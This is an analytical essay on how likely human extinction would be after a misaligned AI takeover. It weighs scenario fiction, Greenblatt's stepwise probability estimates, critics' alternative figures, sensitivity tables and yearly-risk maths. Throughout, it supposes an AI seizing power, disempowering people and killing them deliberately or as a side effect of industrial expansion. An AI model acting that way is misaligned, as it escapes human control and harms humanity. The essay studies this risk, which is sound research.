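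People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations for any reason. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave a higher figure because the invasion made the break easier to picture, even though a break together with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

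In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their own story is unlikely, since every detail is another opportunity to be wrong. They set it in the near future partly because that was easier to write. But they think the ending is easy to predict, because almost all paths lead to it. They think ten or a hundred different stories would make this clearer.

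An ending can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. But a hundred stories would be good evidence only if they were a fair sample of what might happen, and writers choose their plots. Their book also compares humanity to someone playing the chess program Stockfish, who can't predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. The comparison supports the claim that a superintelligent AI would defeat people, but it doesn't help predict what the AI would do after winning, because a chess game ends when somebody wins.

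The stories aren't independent of one another either. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, Larsen and Greenblatt for conversations that inspired his, and Kokotajlo and Larsen published *AI 2027* two months after the date on which Clymer's story opens. Veld's scenario appeared on their group's blog. Because these writers discuss their ideas with each other, their five similar endings are much weaker evidence than they would be if the writers had never met.

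Choosing the most likely event at every step causes the opposite error. Lifland told AXRP that if something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it. Over five years, the chance of it happening at least once is 84 percent. Similarly, if an AI had a 10 percent chance each year of exterminating people, this method would produce a story in which they survive indefinitely, even though their chance of lasting 30 years would be only about 4 percent. Readers can therefore learn very little about the yearly risk from whether people die in a story.

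A good forecasting record is a reason to trust only the kinds of predictions it covers. In 2021, one co-author of *AI 2027* wrote an earlier scenario that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and broad export controls on AI chips. That is a reason to take his forecasts of AI progress seriously, but hardly any reason to trust his guess about how an AI would treat people it had defeated, which nobody has been able to check.

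Scenarios are more useful for finding gaps in an argument. An essay can say that an AI "would no longer need people" without explaining who would then repair the robots, but someone writing a story has to decide. Lifland and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending in which people had many months to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the politics realistic. This suggested to them that a long pause would be hard to achieve.

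A similar exercise would be to write a story in which people live under a misaligned AI for 300 years. The writer would have to explain what happened to the oceans, who had children, and why no redesign of the AI ever removed its reason for sparing people. None of these scenarios covers that long a period. Clymer's survivors expect humanity to live forever, but his story ends soon after they enter the domes.

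## Combining the estimates into a probability

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assigns a number to each step between an AI takeover and human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but because he states his inputs, readers can change one and see how the result changes. All his figures assume a takeover has already happened.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

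Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone would reward it. He thinks impatience, rivalry or neglect would defeat a slight motive about 20 percent of the time, so the chance that a motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent. He also sees a 30 percent chance of a strong motive, one for which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive. This lowers the failure rate from 20 to about 15 percent and raises the 68 percent to 72. The possibility that the AI wouldn't want rapid growth raises it slightly further, which leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

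He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone lower, at 15 percent. He doesn't explain the gap, but 15 percent is also the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone. An AI whose motive was too weak might still leave some people alive in shelters.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people it kills |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| An active wish to kill people or remake them | 4% | Not given, but an 8% chance of many deaths |
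| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| Greenblatt's total | About 25% | About 50% |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

$$1 - (0.85 \times 0.96 \times 0.95) \approx 22\%,$$

which Greenblatt rounds up to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 comes to 51 percent.

These totals depend on his 300-year limit and his broad definition of death, under which humanity would count as extinct if the AI had forcibly altered everyone to adore it.

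He also attributes most of the extinction risk, 15 of the 24 percentage points, to industry that kills people as a side effect rather than to extermination. Another five come from the takeover, including killings afterwards to secure the AI's power. So by his figures, if people survive the takeover, there is only a 4 to 9 percent chance that the AI later sets out to kill everyone and succeeds.

Greenblatt gave other figures in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent. He thought it would kill everyone in two-thirds of those cases, which made extinction about 33 percent likely. He later added that this was too high and suggested 20 percent for more than 99 percent killed, which would put extinction at 20 percent or less. He defined killing slightly differently there, but a gap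 of five or ten points between two people's estimates means little if one person's estimates vary by more than that.

### Where other people disagree

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would have even a slight motive to spare people. The commenter put 1 percent on preferences left over from training, 1 percent on trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 percent on dealings with aliens. The commenter argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people properly, there would probably have been no takeover. Changing only the chance of a motive to 10 to 15 percent raises Greenblatt's estimate of extinction to about 80 percent.

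Christiano's estimates are closer to Greenblatt's. He gave about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He could imagine lowering the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans to 50 percent, but not to 10. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence.

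In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt mainly about the takeover itself. He expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids would hold deaths down until they failed, and then deaths would soar. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. He also doubts that a misaligned AI would calmly weigh people against galaxies, because today's models often misbehave when they lapse into deranged or malicious personas.

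The point about irrationality is a good one, since needing few resources to survive doesn't protect people from an AI that ignores how many resources it uses. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because a plane crash hits everyone on board at once, while a disease or war would reach people across the planet unevenly. A disarmed population under constant surveillance might also be unable to put up the desperate resistance that Levin expects.

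Levin's overall forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. From this he concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. He doesn't show the calculation, but the result follows if every takeover kills more than 1 percent of people and the middle group loses half on average:

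$$\frac{29 + 4}{29 + 8} \approx 89\%.$$

If 13 of the 63 points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the average would fall to 33/50, or 66 percent. Part of his disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore about whether such takeovers are realistic.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's probability of doom as above 95 percent. If that means extinction through a takeover, he must also put the chance of extinction given a takeover above 95 percent, since the overall probability can't be higher than that chance. If no AI in Greenblatt's estimate had any motive to spare people, the probability of extinction would rise only to about 91 percent, because some of the AIs in it don't expand quickly. Getting above 95 percent also requires nearly every AI to expand quickly.

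Soares is less certain about motives than this suggests. He told Christiano that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count an optimized imitation of humanity as survival. He also said he wasn't arguing with high confidence that humanity would not get even a small future. His main disagreement with Greenblatt is over whether a slight motive of this kind would protect living people as they are.

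### Which input matters most

The next table changes one of Greenblatt's inputs at a time. It treats the causes as independent and assumes that one in eight failed motives ends in extinction, which reproduces his 15 percent. The 12.5 percent is the middle of the commenter's range, and the 50 percent chance of a motive is Christiano's lower limit. The other alternatives are illustrative.

| Change | Extinction | Average share of people killed |
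|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 51% |
| Chance of any motive to spare people: 99% | 11% | 44% |
| Chance of any motive to spare people: 50% | 51% | 69% |
| Chance of any motive to spare people: 12.5% | 81% | 87% |
| Motive fails 5% of the time | 22% | 48% |
| Motive fails 50% of the time | 25% | 63% |
| Active motives: 1% extinction, 2% many deaths | 20% | 48% |
| Active motives: 15% extinction, 30% many deaths | 31% | 63% |
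| Takeover kills 5% on average, everyone 1% of the time | 19% | 38% |
| Takeover kills 60% on average, everyone 20% of the time | 35% | 74% |

The chance that the AI has any motive to spare people affects the probability of extinction far more than any other estimate. The violence of the takeover affects the number of deaths almost as much as that chance does. The rate at which such a motive fails seems to have little effect on the probability of extinction, but only because these estimates assume that some people usually survive a failure. If every failure killed everyone, a 50 percent failure rate would make extinction 56 percent likely instead of 25 percent.

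Greenblatt's 85 percent looks somewhat high. He puts the chance that the AI itself would be kind enough at roughly 50 percent, and most of the rest comes from trade with aliens or with parties the AI would never meet. If kindness and trade are independent, the total reaches 85 percent only if trade has a 70 percent chance of supplying a motive. Because such trade is so speculative, that chance could be halved, which raises the probability of extinction to about 37 percent. One in three therefore seems a better central guess than one in four, and anything between 20 and 50 percent is defensible.

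### Turning a total into a yearly rate

We can't tell from a single total probability whether disempowerment would be stable. Greenblatt's 25 percent over 300 years could come from either a constant risk of just under 0.1 percent a year or a dangerous first decade followed by complete safety. People in the fiftieth year of the AI's rule would still face that yearly risk in the first case but none in the second.

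If the yearly chance of extermination is $m(t)$, the chance of surviving to time $T$ is

$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T m(t)\,dt\right).$$

Any constant risk, however small, eventually kills everyone. Survival can last forever only if the risk falls fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. A risk that starts at $m_0$ and halves every $h$ years has a total of $m_0h/\ln 2$. If the risk instead falls in inverse proportion to time, its total grows without limit.

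| Yearly chance of extermination | Survival after 300 years | Survival after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 5% | Practically zero |
| 0.1%, constant | 74% | Practically zero |
| 1%, halving every 10 years | 87% | 87% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 49% | 49% |
| 1%, falling to half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30 | 71% | 32% |

The first and third rows start with the same risk, but the chance of surviving three centuries is 5 percent in the first and 87 percent in the third, where the risk falls over time. The risk could fall this way if the AI grew more secure and wealthy. But a permanent source of danger, such as a small chance in every redesign that the AI loses its concern for people, would keep the risk from falling to zero. Even if the risk levelled off at 0.01 percent a year, people would survive only 10,000 years on average.

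The risk probably wouldn't fall smoothly from the start. Suppose the chance of everyone dying is 0.2 percent a year for the seven years in which the AI needs workers, 5 percent a year during five years of rapid expansion, and 0.02 percent a year after that. Humanity would then have about a 72 percent chance of surviving 300 years, with nearly four-fifths of the total risk falling in the five years of expansion.

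### Errors in combining the numbers

Adding Greenblatt's average deaths from expansion and takeover to his 8 percent for active motives gives 63 percent, well above his total of about 50. The sum counts some people twice, because some of those killed in the takeover would otherwise have died during the expansion, for example when the oceans boil. It is also double counting to lower the chance that the AI cares about people because it took over, and then lower it again because it is misaligned, since both facts are largely the same evidence.

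The probability of extinction can rise or fall when risks or protections are linked. If the AIs that kill everyone for security are the same ones that would have boiled the oceans, the three causes overlap, and the probability could be as low as 15 percent, compared with 24 percent if they never overlapped. With a 50 percent chance of kindness and a 70 percent chance of trade, the chance of having at least one is 85 percent if they are independent, but only 70 percent if every AI that is kind would also have traded. The probability of extinction would then be about 35 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction, but they warn that separate routes to catastrophe can share the same weaknesses.

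The number of steps also affects the result. Readers of Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* debated the "multiple stages fallacy", in which dividing an event into many stages leads a forecaster to too low a probability. Six stages at 80 percent each give 26 percent. If each stage becomes more likely once the earlier ones have happened, and 95 percent is closer to the truth, the result is 74 percent. Greenblatt's estimate is open to the opposite error because it lists ways to die. Adding ten more causes with a 5 percent chance each would raise extinction from 22 to 54 percent, so a long list can produce a high estimate even if none of the arguments is strong.

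### Why surveys rarely help

A survey of 59 AI safety leaders in February 2026 found a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If all of that came from AI takeovers, the chance of extinction would be about 6 percent if a takeover kills everyone a quarter of the time, or about 22 percent if it does so nine times in ten. One respondent separated the two outcomes, putting extinction below 10 percent but seeing a significant chance of disempowerment.

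The best-known survey of AI researchers also combines extinction and disempowerment in a single question. Its 2023 edition asked 1,321 of them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. An audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent when asked a version of the same question before the event. The survey's organizers point out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar medians. This makes the result more robust, but all four versions were about extinction or similar outcomes.

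*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the researchers' question. The models were probably trained on the same published surveys, so their answers aren't 241 independent estimates.

Individual forecasts are also hard to compare, because they cover different periods and depend on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several by current and former AI company employees. Hubinger gave over 10 percent for the next decade. Geoffrey Irving gave about 50 percent with no stated period, and Marcus Williams reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. None of these figures is conditional on a takeover, so we can't infer from them what the forecasters think would happen after one.

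A useful survey would ask for the chance of a takeover, then for the chance that, given a takeover, everyone dies within 10 years and within 300 years. It would also ask how many of those deaths would be deliberate.

### What should change the estimate

New evidence should move an estimate according to how much more likely that evidence is if people die than if they live. Someone who starts with a 25 percent probability that people die, and then sees evidence twice as likely in that case, should move to 40 percent. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases shouldn't change the estimate, however alarming it is.

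The easiest sign to measure is the number of people needed to run the AI supply chain, which Cotra wants someone to count. If it fell from tens of millions to thousands before any takeover, people would lose the years of protection their labor might have given them. Analysts could also track how long robots run between breakdowns and what share of repairs other robots do. These figures would mostly change the estimate of when people might die. They would change the estimate of whether people die only if the delay gave them time to recover control.

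Evidence about motives should change the extinction estimate most. Researchers could test whether models accept real losses on a task to avoid harming people, and whether they still give up the same share of what is at stake when the stakes grow a thousandfold. An AI that gives up a fixed share is much safer than one that gives up a fixed amount. If models lost this willingness when trained to compete, the estimated chance of such a motive should fall well below 85 percent.

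The number of leading AIs matters too, since rivalry would make a takeover more violent. Better defenses against engineered diseases should lower the expected deaths from a takeover, and factories in space would make it easier for an AI to leave Earth alone.

After a takeover, people could learn more from what the AI built than from how it treated them while it needed them. Sealed habitats and a limit on waste heat would be good signs, especially if the AI accepted slower growth to provide them. If solar panels were spreading over farmland and the AI was building no other food supply, people would have reason to expect mass death within a few years, even if the AI had never harmed anyone.
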